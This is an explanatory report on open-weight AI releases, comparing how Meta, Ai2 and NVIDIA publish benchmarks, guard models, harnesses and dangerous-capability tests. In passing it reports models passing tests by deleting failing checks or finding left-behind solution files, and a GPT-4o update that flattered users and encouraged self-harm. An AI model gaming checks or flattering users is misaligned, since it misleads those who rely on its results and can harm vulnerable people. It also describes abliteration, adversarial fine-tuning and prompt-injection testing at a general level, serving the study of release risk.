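# Releasing model weights with evaluation tools: industry practice and the open-weights safety debate

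## Open weights, evaluation tools and what a release can include

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and they determine how it responds to an input. A model is open-weight if its developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama, DeepSeek with R1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Some developers publish little besides the weights. A few also publish the benchmark tasks they used to test the model, the code that ran them, or a study of what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. People who work on AI safety disagree about how useful these additions are, and about whether developers should release the weights of very capable models at all.

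The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into three parts: the architecture (the layout of the network), the parameters (which include the weights), and the inference code that runs it. Someone who has all three no longer needs the developer to run the model. A user of an online service sends text to a company's computers and gets text back, and the company decides which version to run, which filters to apply and who may have an account. When people host a model themselves, their data stays with them, the version stays fixed, and they can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) without restriction, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025).

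Using open weights requires hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 3.1 model needs at least eight high-end graphics chips at about $25,000 each, even with its weights stored at reduced precision, and that the chips for DeepSeek's v3 cost $256,000. Renting machines by the hour is often easier, and the smallest models run on a personal computer. Many academic researchers still cannot easily run the largest models, even though they can download the weights freely.

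### From closed to open

Downloadable weights are one point on a longer range. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access:

- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the system.
- **Staged:** the developer widens access in steps.
- **Hosted:** the public uses the model through a website or app.
- **API:** outside programs send requests to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it, on the developer's machines.
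- **Downloadable:** outsiders can obtain the weights.
- **Fully open:** every component is public, training data included.

In a staged release, a developer moves along this range in steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing it in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Leaks can disrupt such a plan. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Gated downloads, where the developer approves each applicant, have a similar weakness because an approved user can pass the files on.

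Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers "open-weight" more accurate for most of these models, because their developers withhold the training code and data. Llama's licence also restricts how people may use the model. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires much more: the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, the complete code for training and running it, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, provided they describe it completely.

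Sources sometimes disagree about whether a model counts as open-source AI. Slides from the OSPO Alliance's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2025) list OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and BLOOM, from the research community BigScience, as examples of open-source AI, and list Llama and Mixtral as non-compliant. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) had classed BLOOM as only "source-available" because its licence limits use.

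The "open source" label is a limited guide to whether outsiders can check a developer's safety claims. The Open Source Initiative's definition covers code for validation and testing, but it does not require test results or logs. A developer could therefore meet the definition without publishing any scores, while another could keep its training data secret and still release everything others need to repeat its tests.

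### What a release can contain

White and colleagues break a complete release into 17 components and sort them into three classes. The lowest class holds the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results and short documents describing the model and its data. They judge this enough to use and modify a model, but not to confirm everything its producer claims. The next class, "Open Tooling", adds the code and data for evaluation, so outsiders can start to test those claims. The top class adds the training datasets and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

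The framework measures completeness, and its 17 components include neither guard models nor tests of deliberately modified models. The list below adds both.

| Component | What it is | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer's short account of the model, its intended uses, risks and test results | What the developer claims, and whether later findings contradict it |
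| Reported scores | Results on benchmarks, with the name and version of each test | How the model compares with others that took the same test under the same conditions |
| Benchmark tasks | The questions or problems, with answers or grading rules | Whether the test measures what its name suggests, and whether its answer key is right |
| Harness and settings | The code that puts tasks to a model, gives it tools and scores its answers, with the prompts and options chosen | Whether the same score comes out again |
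| Raw logs | The full record of what the model received, what it produced and how the grader marked it | Whether the model solved the tasks, refused them or found a way round them |
| Guard model | A separate model that screens prompts or answers | How much harmful content the filter catches and how much harmless content it blocks |
| Adversarial fine-tuning results | A report on the model after testers trained it further towards harmful use | How bad a modified copy might be, as far as the testers' effort and method allow |
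| Training data | The text and other material the model learned from | Whether test questions were in it, and whether hazardous material was |

Reported scores are the most common of these, but they are weak evidence on their own because the same weights can score quite differently depending on how they are tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government institutes with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers what affects scores, including the wording of prompts, how much the model reasons before it answers, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are on. Answers vary somewhat even when the tester sets randomness to zero. The network therefore advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider,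 the exact version of the test code and every relevant setting, and to keep complete logs. This advice is for independent testers, but a developer who wants others to repeat a result has to publish much the same information.

Readers of the logs can also see when a model scored well without doing the task, which an average score can't show. Models sometimes search for the answers online, delete the check that their program fails, or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment.

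An outsider who hosts an open-weights model may unknowingly run a damaged version of it, because of a bug in the serving software, the wrong template for formatting conversations, or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's reported scores and investigating any large gap. This check is sensible, but a lower score could mean either that the copy is faulty or that the developer's reported score was too high, and it is hard to tell which without the original evaluation harness and settings.

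Publishing the tasks also means that later models may train on them and then do better than they would on unseen questions. Keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk but makes the test harder for others to inspect. There is no settled practice for balancing the two. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, is still drafting guidance on benchmark evaluations. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, it said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

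### Tools that test and tools that protect

Guard models and evaluations do different jobs, though developers tend to present them together as parts of one safety effort. A guard model is a safeguard that a company can run alongside, for example, a customer-service chatbot built on open weights to block abusive requests. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have all released companion models of this kind. They help a company that wants the filter on, but they don't stop a person who wants harmful output, because whoever runs the weights can leave the filter out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such external tools trivial to disable.

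Safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse certain requests, also offers protection and takes somewhat more work to undo. Benchmarks, harnesses and logs provide information but don't change how dangerous the model is. The value of that information depends on someone acting on it.

An adversarial fine-tuning test belongs with the evaluations, though it resembles an attack. The tester trains the model towards harmful use, as a malicious person might, and measures what it can then do. Few developers report having done this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data with safety in mind, if only in a sentence or two. Only the documentation for gpt-oss included a test of tampering, meaning changes that others make to a model's weights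 or internal workings after release. Casper and colleagues note that developers may have run tests they did not write up, so the count measures disclosure, but outsiders cannot use undisclosed tests to judge a model.

### What changes once the weights are public

The safety debate centers on three facts about released weights: nobody can recall the copies, anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see how people use the model.

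Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show that releasing weights is irreversible. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this does not remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

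Users regularly find prompts that bypass the safeguards of closed models, but people who have a model's weights can also change the model itself. They can fine-tune it on harmful examples or use "abliteration", which suppresses its tendency to refuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that searching Hugging Face for "abliterated" returns more than 8,000 models. This count is weak evidence of harm, because many people want an unrestricted model for harmless reasons. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but this is less reassuring when users can download a ready-made version without needing the skill.

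Developers can try to build in tamper resistance, measured by how much further training a safeguard survives. Casper and colleagues expect that enough training on enough data will undo any safeguard, so they see the realistic aim as making the attack burdensome. They are unsure whether even that is achievable, because an attack of thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

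Developers can also monitor how people use a closed model. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using its closed model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because the requests passed through its own systems. When someone runs a model on a private machine, the developer has no record of the requests. As a result, neither side of the debate can say with much confidence how often people misuse open-weight models or how much good they do with them.

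Whether a particular release is too dangerous still depends on what the model can do, its marginal risk (the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible), and what the public gains. Some of those gains are in safety. With the weights, researchers can examine the computations inside a model as well as its answers. They can repeat a developer's adversarial fine-tuning test or try a harsher one, and they can return to exactly the same model a year later, even if a hosted service has changed or withdrawn it. They can do all of this without asking for access. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

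According to Casper and colleagues, some open-weight developers impose legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith testing of their safeguards. Wider access makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find a flaw. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

### Three questions to ask of a release

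To rerun an evaluation, outsiders need the weights, the tasks, the harness and the settings. If one is missing, they can run a similar test, but a different result will not show which result was wrong. For some dangerous subjects, a developer has good reason to withhold the tasks, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge may contain some of that knowledge. The public then has to rely on the people who have seen them.

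Testing a model as shipped, with its refusals intact, shows what ordinary users will encounter, but it may badly understate what a determined person could get out of the same files by modifying the model. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should do additional testing before release, beyond the methods already established for closed models.

The timing of a test matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model but copies of released weights are permanent. Tools published with the weights may help users choose a model and help researchers improve the next one, but by then the developer has already decided to release the weights. The published files seldom show whether a test's result could have stopped the release. To judge that, readers need to know when the developer ran the test and whether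 anyone had decided beforehand what result would have kept the weights private.

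## Meta: benchmarks and filter models published with Llama

In December 2023 Meta started Purple Llama, a project to publish safety tools for developers using Llama or other models. The first releases were CyberSecEval, a benchmark for security risks, and Llama Guard, a filter model. Meta had particular reason to worry about code, because programmers were already accepting a lot of it from AI assistants. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) cites GitHub's claim that Copilot generated 46% of the code on its platform, and an earlier study that found 40% of AI code suggestions vulnerable.

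### How CyberSecEval works

The first version measures how often a model writes insecure code for a programmer who means no harm, and how often it helps someone who openly asks for help with an attack.

For the insecure-code tests, Bhatt and colleagues built the Insecure Code Detector, which uses 189 rules to search code for 50 known bad practices in eight programming languages. They ran it over open-source code and turned the insecure passages it found into tests. In the autocomplete tests, the model receives the ten lines before the insecure one and continues from there. In the instruction tests, another language model turns the original code into a written request, and the tested model writes code to fit it. A model's score is its pass rate, the share of answers in which the detector finds nothing. A model could pass by writing nonsense, so they also measured how closely each answer resembled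 the original code.

Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, and the detector flagged insecure code in 30% of the tests on average. The true rate is probably higher. In a sample of 50 answers per language that they labelled by hand, 96% of the answers the detector flagged were insecure (its precision), but it flagged only 79% of the insecure ones (its recall). If those samples are representative, the true rate is 30% × 0.96 ÷ 0.79, or about 36%. Models that were better at coding tended to write insecure code more often. Bhatt and colleagues speculate that a model that learns more from its training data also picks up more of the insecure coding practices in it.

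For the attack tests, security engineers wrote sentence fragments: openings such as "As a security analyst", ways of framing a request, and attack techniques from the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK. Bhatt and colleagues combined the fragments into requests and used Meta's Llama-70b-chat model to reword them for variety, producing 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten attack categories. Each tested model answered every prompt three times, and a pattern matcher identified the refusals. For the remaining answers, Llama-70b-chat described what the answer would mean for an attack, and another Meta model, CodeLlama-13b, judged whether it would help the attacker.

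On average, the models complied with 53% of the requests (52% in one passage of the paper). Code Llama models complied more often than Llama 2 models, perhaps because they were better at the work and had less safety training. Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 answers by hand and found that the automated judgement had 94% precision and 84% recall.

These scores describe models from 2023, but the method still shows what such a test can establish. The insecure-code score is useful to a company that plans to use the model without modifying it. The attack score is less useful for judging open weights, because it largely measures whether the model refuses, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. It also doesn't show whether an attack would work, because Bhatt and colleagues asked each question in a single exchange and did not check whether the answers could be combined into a complete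 attack.

Bhatt and colleagues released the code and test cases under the permissive MIT licence, so outsiders can read the rules, look for flaws the rules miss, and run the tests on new models. They labelled the tests drawn from open-source code with the source repository, so that developers could exclude it from their training data.

### Llama Guard and the later tools

Llama Guard is a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters that Meta fine-tuned to classify text and released with its weights. An operator gives it a list of risk categories along with a user's prompt or the main model's answer, and it labels the text as safe or unsafe and identifies the category of any unsafe text. The operator can change the list without retraining the guard model. For example, a medical service might allow questions about drug doses that a school would block. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports that the model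 matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public datasets, despite being trained on a fairly small dataset.

After the first CyberSecEval paper, Meta published two more by August 2024, each adding new tests, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such benchmarks. The additions included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, and autonomous attacks, in which the model carries out the steps itself. Meta has since helped create tools for defenders, including AutoPatchBench, a 2025 benchmark for AI-written security fixes. It has also released LlamaFirewall, which screens a model's inputs and inspects its reasoning for signs of prompt injection.

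Outsiders found a serious problem with the second version of CyberSecEval. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, recounts that Meta's models scored poorly on its exploitation tests, and that Meta concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Other researchers then ran the tests while letting the model reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. In the third version, Meta acknowledged the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation but, according to Stein-Perlman, kept the same method. He considers Meta's conclusion invalid, and the rerun supports him because it shows that the low score on that test came from the way Meta ran it. The researchers could discover this only because Meta had published the tasks.

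### The Code World Model report

In September 2025 Meta released the weights of Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code, together with a study of its dangerous capabilities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney et al., 2025) concluded that CWM posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem, and gave this as the reason for releasing it.

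The May 2026 version of *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) contains the full comparison. Meta tested CWM against three open-weight models: its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Meta argues that if CWM is no better than these models at hacking, or at work relevant to biological and chemical weapons, a malicious person gains little by downloading it. This is a marginal-risk argument, so it can hold even if CWM has some dangerous capabilities.

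| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Hack The Box: machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's private software-exploitation tasks, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| WMDP-Bio: multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test: troubleshooting laboratory work | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
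| BioLP-Bench: finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

CWM never beat the best of the other three models on these tests, though it beat some of them. Its virology score was close to the human experts' 22%, which would look worrying without the other models' scores for comparison. The hacking results are too close to rank the models confidently, but Meta only needed to show that CWM wasn't clearly ahead.

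Song and colleagues acknowledge that the tests had limits. In the hacking tests, the models had only two basic tools for running commands and code, and 15 minutes for each of their ten attempts. None of the tests reproduced a full corporate network with defenders responding.

Song and colleagues also left out adversarial fine-tuning, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They said they assumed that a potential malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. They called such testing valuable and said they intended to explore it in future evaluations. A month before CWM's release, OpenAI had argued in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of open weights should include adversarial fine-tuning.

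Stein-Perlman called Meta's reasoning "totally wrong", because anyone with the skill can retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else. This objection seems right, since unskilled users can already download "abliterated" models from Hugging Face. With CWM, people might not even need to remove the refusals, since Meta also released the weights from before the model's instruction training.

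Stein-Perlman is unsure how much the omission affected Meta's conclusion. He thinks models generally don't refuse most of these tests, partly because the tasks are only stand-ins for dangerous work, so removing refusals might not change the scores much. Training a model in dangerous skills might not matter either, if people can do the same with existing open models. He thought the evaluations were mediocre but called the report the best of its kind that Meta had published.

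Refusals could have biased the comparison against CWM. Song and colleagues noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on a hacking challenge instead of attempting it, which may have lowered its score. Removing this behavior could have raised the baseline that CWM had to stay below. But two models with similar scores as shipped may respond quite differently to the same extra training. To measure this, Meta would have had to fine-tune and retest both CWM and the comparison models. Meta's results support the claim that CWM as shipped adds little risk, but they provide much weaker evidence about modified copies.

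Meta's *Code World Model License* (2025) restricts the model to noncommercial research, and Meta asks users to share their contact details before downloading it. These conditions may discourage careless use, but they probably would not stop someone planning an attack.

### What came with Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for carrying out tasks with software tools, on August 10, 2026. *Muse Glimmer* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes it as Meta's first open-weights release since Llama 4, a count that leaves out CWM, and its first under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. Artificial Analysis gave it 35 points on its general index, against 57 for Meta's closed flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta's engineers compressed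 the weights to less than 20 gigabytes so that the model could run on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics card.

Meta's release page, *Muse Glimmer*, offers the full-precision weights for fine-tuning and research, compressed versions for different software, and a small companion model that speeds up the output. It lists no benchmark or guard model, so operators who want to filter prompts or answers have to get a filter separately. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta recommends adding guardrails and says it tested the model together with filters on prompts and answers.

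The card does include scores and some practical help for testers. On a prompt-injection test, attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma4-31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Meta also warns that the model may produce no answer if a tester gives it too little room to reason. The test then counts this as a wrong answer, with no reason recorded in the logs, so an outsider who didn't know this could easily underestimate the model.

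Meta rated Muse Glimmer "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risks, cyber risks and loss of control (people losing the ability to oversee or stop an AI system). It ran chemical and biological benchmarks on the model itself. Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, between Qwen3.6-27B at 33.7% and Gemma4-31B at 43.5%. Meta inferred the cyber and loss-of-control ratings from Muse Spark 1.0, the stronger model in the family, which had received the same ratings. It had distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark 1.0, training it to imitate the larger model's outputs.

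This inference is a reasonable first guess, because weaker models are often less dangerous. But Muse Spark was closed when Meta assessed it, so the inference applies to modified copies of Muse Glimmer only if Meta's rating of Muse Spark accounted for outsiders retraining it.

### Meta's current rules for open release

Unlike the CWM report, the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, says that for open-weight releases Meta will consider adversaries who can change a model's behaviour through further training. If Meta is thinking of releasing a model's weights, it will train the model in the relevant dangerous domain to estimate the upper limit of its capabilities. As written, this largely answers Stein-Perlman's objection.

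Meta has also changed how it responds to high-risk and critical ratings. Under the first version, from February 2025, it would not release a model it rated high-risk and would stop developing one it rated critical. It can now proceed in both cases once it has tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. However, a model now reaches these ratings more easily, because it only has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario rather than "uniquely enable" one.

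Whether Meta can openly release a high-risk model depends largely on what it accepts as a safeguard. If the safeguard has to withstand extensive retraining, Meta may be unable to release any such model openly, since Casper and colleagues expect enough training to undo any safeguard. But Meta does not state a ban on such releases. Its example of an acceptable result in biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on one test, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta does not specify in that example whether the attacks include retraining.

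None of this strictly applied to Muse Glimmer. Meta's definition of "Frontier AI" mainly covers models that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous domain than its existing models or the most advanced ones, and Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark. Meta says it assessed the model anyway as a precaution. The definition still leaves a gap, because as Meta's closed models improve, it can release stronger open models without treating them as frontier AI. The exceptions are models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and models as capable as one Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards.

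### The advantages of writing the test

A developer that writes its own test decides what to measure, which tools the model gets, which rivals to compare it with and what score should cause concern. In CyberSecEval, Meta's models also helped write the attack prompts and judge the answers, and other models from the same families were among those tested. The hand-checked answers make it less likely that this badly distorted the results, and the results weren't especially flattering to Meta. The second version's exploitation tests are more troubling, because Meta drew a reassuring conclusion from a test that gave the models too little help.

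By 2025 Meta was also relying on tests that outsiders could not inspect, so they have only Meta's account of the results. For CWM it used its own private exploitation tasks and two private biology tests it developed with outside experts. Its current framework also keeps some evaluations from the teams that train its models, so that they can't tune a model to pass.

Outsiders can check part of Meta's cyber rating for Muse Glimmer. Under Meta's framework, a model that solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, is provisionally high-risk, and Meta will not release it before running harder tests. Meta names Cybench, a public benchmark, as one source of such challenges, so anyone with the hardware and skill can fine-tune Muse Glimmer for hacking and see whether it reaches that level. If it did, that would be a reason to doubt the rating, which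 Meta inferred from another model, though it would not prove that Muse Glimmer is dangerous.

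## Ai2 and NVIDIA: evaluations that outsiders can rerun

Meta kept some of its tests private, so outsiders can't check those results. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, and the chipmaker NVIDIA publish the weights and training data for their main language models, along with the code and settings used to produce most of the scores they report. Anyone with the hardware can rerun those tests and compare the scores.

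Ai2 wrote an evaluation standard because different papers reported different scores for the same models. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 2 13B had scored from 48.8% to 67.6%, depending on the source. On one leaderboard it nearly tied with the newer Llama 3 8B (59.4% against 60.2%), while in Meta's own figures the newer model led by 11 points. The testers had used different prompts and shown the models between zero and 25 worked examples.

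OLMES fixes these choices for ten popular multiple-choice tests. Ai2 published the prompts and code along with its reason for each choice.

### What has to stay the same

A benchmark's name rarely identifies an exact set of questions, so testers first have to specify the task version. The portion of HellaSwag, a common-sense test, that OLMES uses has 10,042 questions. OLMES samples 1,000 of them with a fixed random seed so that everyone gets the same ones. NVIDIA ran OSWorld, which tests how well a model operates a desktop computer, using only the 361 tasks that don't need Google Drive.

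OLMES also specifies the prompt format, putting "Question:" before most questions and "Answer:" after them. It adds a space before each option letter, because most models treat a letter at the start of a line as a different unit of text from the same letter after a space.

A bigger choice is whether to include the answer options in the prompt. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists options A to D and the model answers with a letter. In the "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation. Often only the cloze format reveals a weaker model's knowledge, so OLMES allows both and keeps the better score. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% in the leaderboard's cloze test and 79.3% in the multiple-choice format under OLMES.

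The cloze format also needs a rule for comparing answers of different lengths, since longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. For ARC-Challenge, OLMES gives answer *a* to question *q* the score ln[P(*a* | *q*) ÷ P(*a* | "Answer:")]. This measures how much the question raises the answer's probability compared with the bare word "Answer:". For HellaSwag, OLMES divides ln P(*a* | *q*) by the number of characters in the answer. Gu and colleagues tried four such rules on 15 models and found that using one fixed rule per test lowered scores only slightly compared with choosing the best rule for each model.

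The worked examples in the prompt have to match too. OLMES always uses the same five, which Ai2 picked by hand so that the correct answers weren't nearly all the same letter. The default settings in NVIDIA's *Stage 3* guide include a version of ARC-Challenge with 25 examples. Outsiders can repeat either test but can't compare scores between the two.

When the model works as an agent, the tester must also fix its tools and time limits. In the NVIDIA talk *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, Chlebus lists details that are often missing from reported scores, such as which search tool the model had and whether it could make ten tool calls, fifty or an unlimited number. Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, and the maximum length of an answer. If the model reaches that limit before finishing, one tester may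 mark the answer wrong while another drops it from the average.

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. "Pass@1" is the chance of success on a single attempt, while "pass@32" counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance on each attempt would have a pass@32 of 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%, if the attempts were independent. NVIDIA reported pass@32 on a mathematics competition in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It used pass@1 for two coding tests in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), generating 32 answers per problem to get a steadier estimate.

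Finally, the evaluator has to extract and grade the model's answer. For its newest large model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to grade several tests. Luna is closed, so if OpenAI changes or withdraws it, nobody can repeat those scores exactly. Scores also depend on the scoring rule. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Super solved 47.1% of the subproblems in SciCode, a scientific programming test, but only 15.1% of the full problems, which require every subproblem to be right. ExploitBench, discussed later with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, also has two scoring rules.

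### What the newest releases include

In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) published a step-by-step guide to rerunning its tests of Nemotron Nano 9B v2. According to Chlebus, the company has published full evaluation settings with every model release since Nemotron 3 Nano in December. Its NeMo Evaluator tool reads these settings from a file and runs each test in a container, a package that keeps the software versions fixed. NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 nano 30b a3b* model card links to the containers, the settings and a tutorial.

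In the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA listed six tests that its open tools didn't yet support, including BrowseComp, in which a model searches the web for hard-to-find facts. NVIDIA ran these tests with either the benchmark's official code or its own unpublished code.

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Super and the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as base models, finished models and compressed copies, along with training datasets and recipes. It moved its evaluations to another open tool, NeMo Gym, and published settings and a rerun guide there. BrowseComp now has a public harness. Outsiders can therefore check most of Super's scores, but eight image and video tests are still outside the open tools, and one chat benchmark is internal to NVIDIA.

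Sometimes a benchmark's creator has not released the code to run it. NVIDIA explains in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) that it had to write its own version of the GaRAGe benchmark for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a small model for conversation, because no public code was available.

Ai2's recent models include Olmo 3 (late 2025) and Olmo Hybrid (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the larger Olmo 3 base model as the best fully open model of its size, though it trails the top open-weight models by a few points on some tests. Ai2 evaluates both releases with a newer test suite, OlmoBaseEval, which covers mathematics and code as well as multiple-choice questions.

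### How much the harness can change a score

NVIDIA tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Nemotron 3.5 Super on BrowseComp with two harnesses, and a different model led on each, so either developer could have claimed the better model by choosing the harness. On NVIDIA's own harness, DeepSeek's model scored 84.2% and Nemotron 78.9%. On the other, which is based on the open-source coding agent OpenCode, DeepSeek's model scored 64.8% and Nemotron 72.4%.

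GPT-6 Astra is an even larger example, but only of the measurement problem, because OpenAI has not released its weights. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and a model scores well by solving them in few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations when they fill the context window.

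| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, slightly understates the harness's effect because the two runs used different effort settings. At the "high" setting, the harness alone accounts for 45 points. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

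News outlets compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the Standard harness. TNW did this too, as its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that turning on the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

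OpenAI wants evaluators to use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize wants a harness that treats every company's model alike, and now reports both results. Both positions are reasonable, because a shared harness is better for ranking models and a tailored one shows more of what a model can do. The higher score matters more for judging danger, because people who download a model can use whatever harness works best. A low score from a basic harness could be falsely reassuring, as it was with Meta's exploitation tests.

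Finding that higher number may take several tries. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 Super in six coding harnesses, and Claude Code gave the best result on one benchmark and Codex on another.

### Do the same numbers come out?

Gensyn, a company that builds tools for verifying AI training, reran Ai2's tests on OLMo 2 1B while developing its own model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gensyn used the public weights and a fixed version of the OLMES code, and that its scores matched Ai2's wherever both used the same question format. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gensyn got 26.9%, exactly the score Ai2 had published. This is good evidence that the procedure is repeatable, but it's an easy case because the model is small, the test involves no tools, and guessing among four options would score about 25%.

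Ai2 has also tested one of NVIDIA's models, Nemotron 3 Nano. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Nemotron scores 86.3% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but only 4.6% on MATH, a harder set on which Olmo Hybrid scores 41.8%. The harder problems could explain some of the drop, but the harness might also have failed to recognise the model's answers, and outsiders need the logs to check. Nemotron's mathematics average is 53.2%, just below Olmo Hybrid's 55.1%, but it would have been about 66% if Nemotron had equalled Olmo Hybrid on MATH. Ai2 used its own test suite, so this result doesn't show that NVIDIA's scores are wrong.

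NVIDIA doesn't always get the same numbers from its own tests. Its model card for Lightning, *nemotron 3.5 lightning 30b a3b*, reports 39.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software bugs, while the technical report gives 37.1% for what appears to be the same full-precision version. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model card reports 75.4% and the technical report 76.5%. NVIDIA warns that scores vary between runs because of random sampling and, on some tests, inconsistent judges. An outsider who gets a score two points from the reported one on tests like these hasn't necessarily found a mistake, and a two-point lead over a rival doesn't mean much.

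Hardware is another source of variation. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. This small difference can lead a model to choose a different word, which may then change the rest of a long answer.

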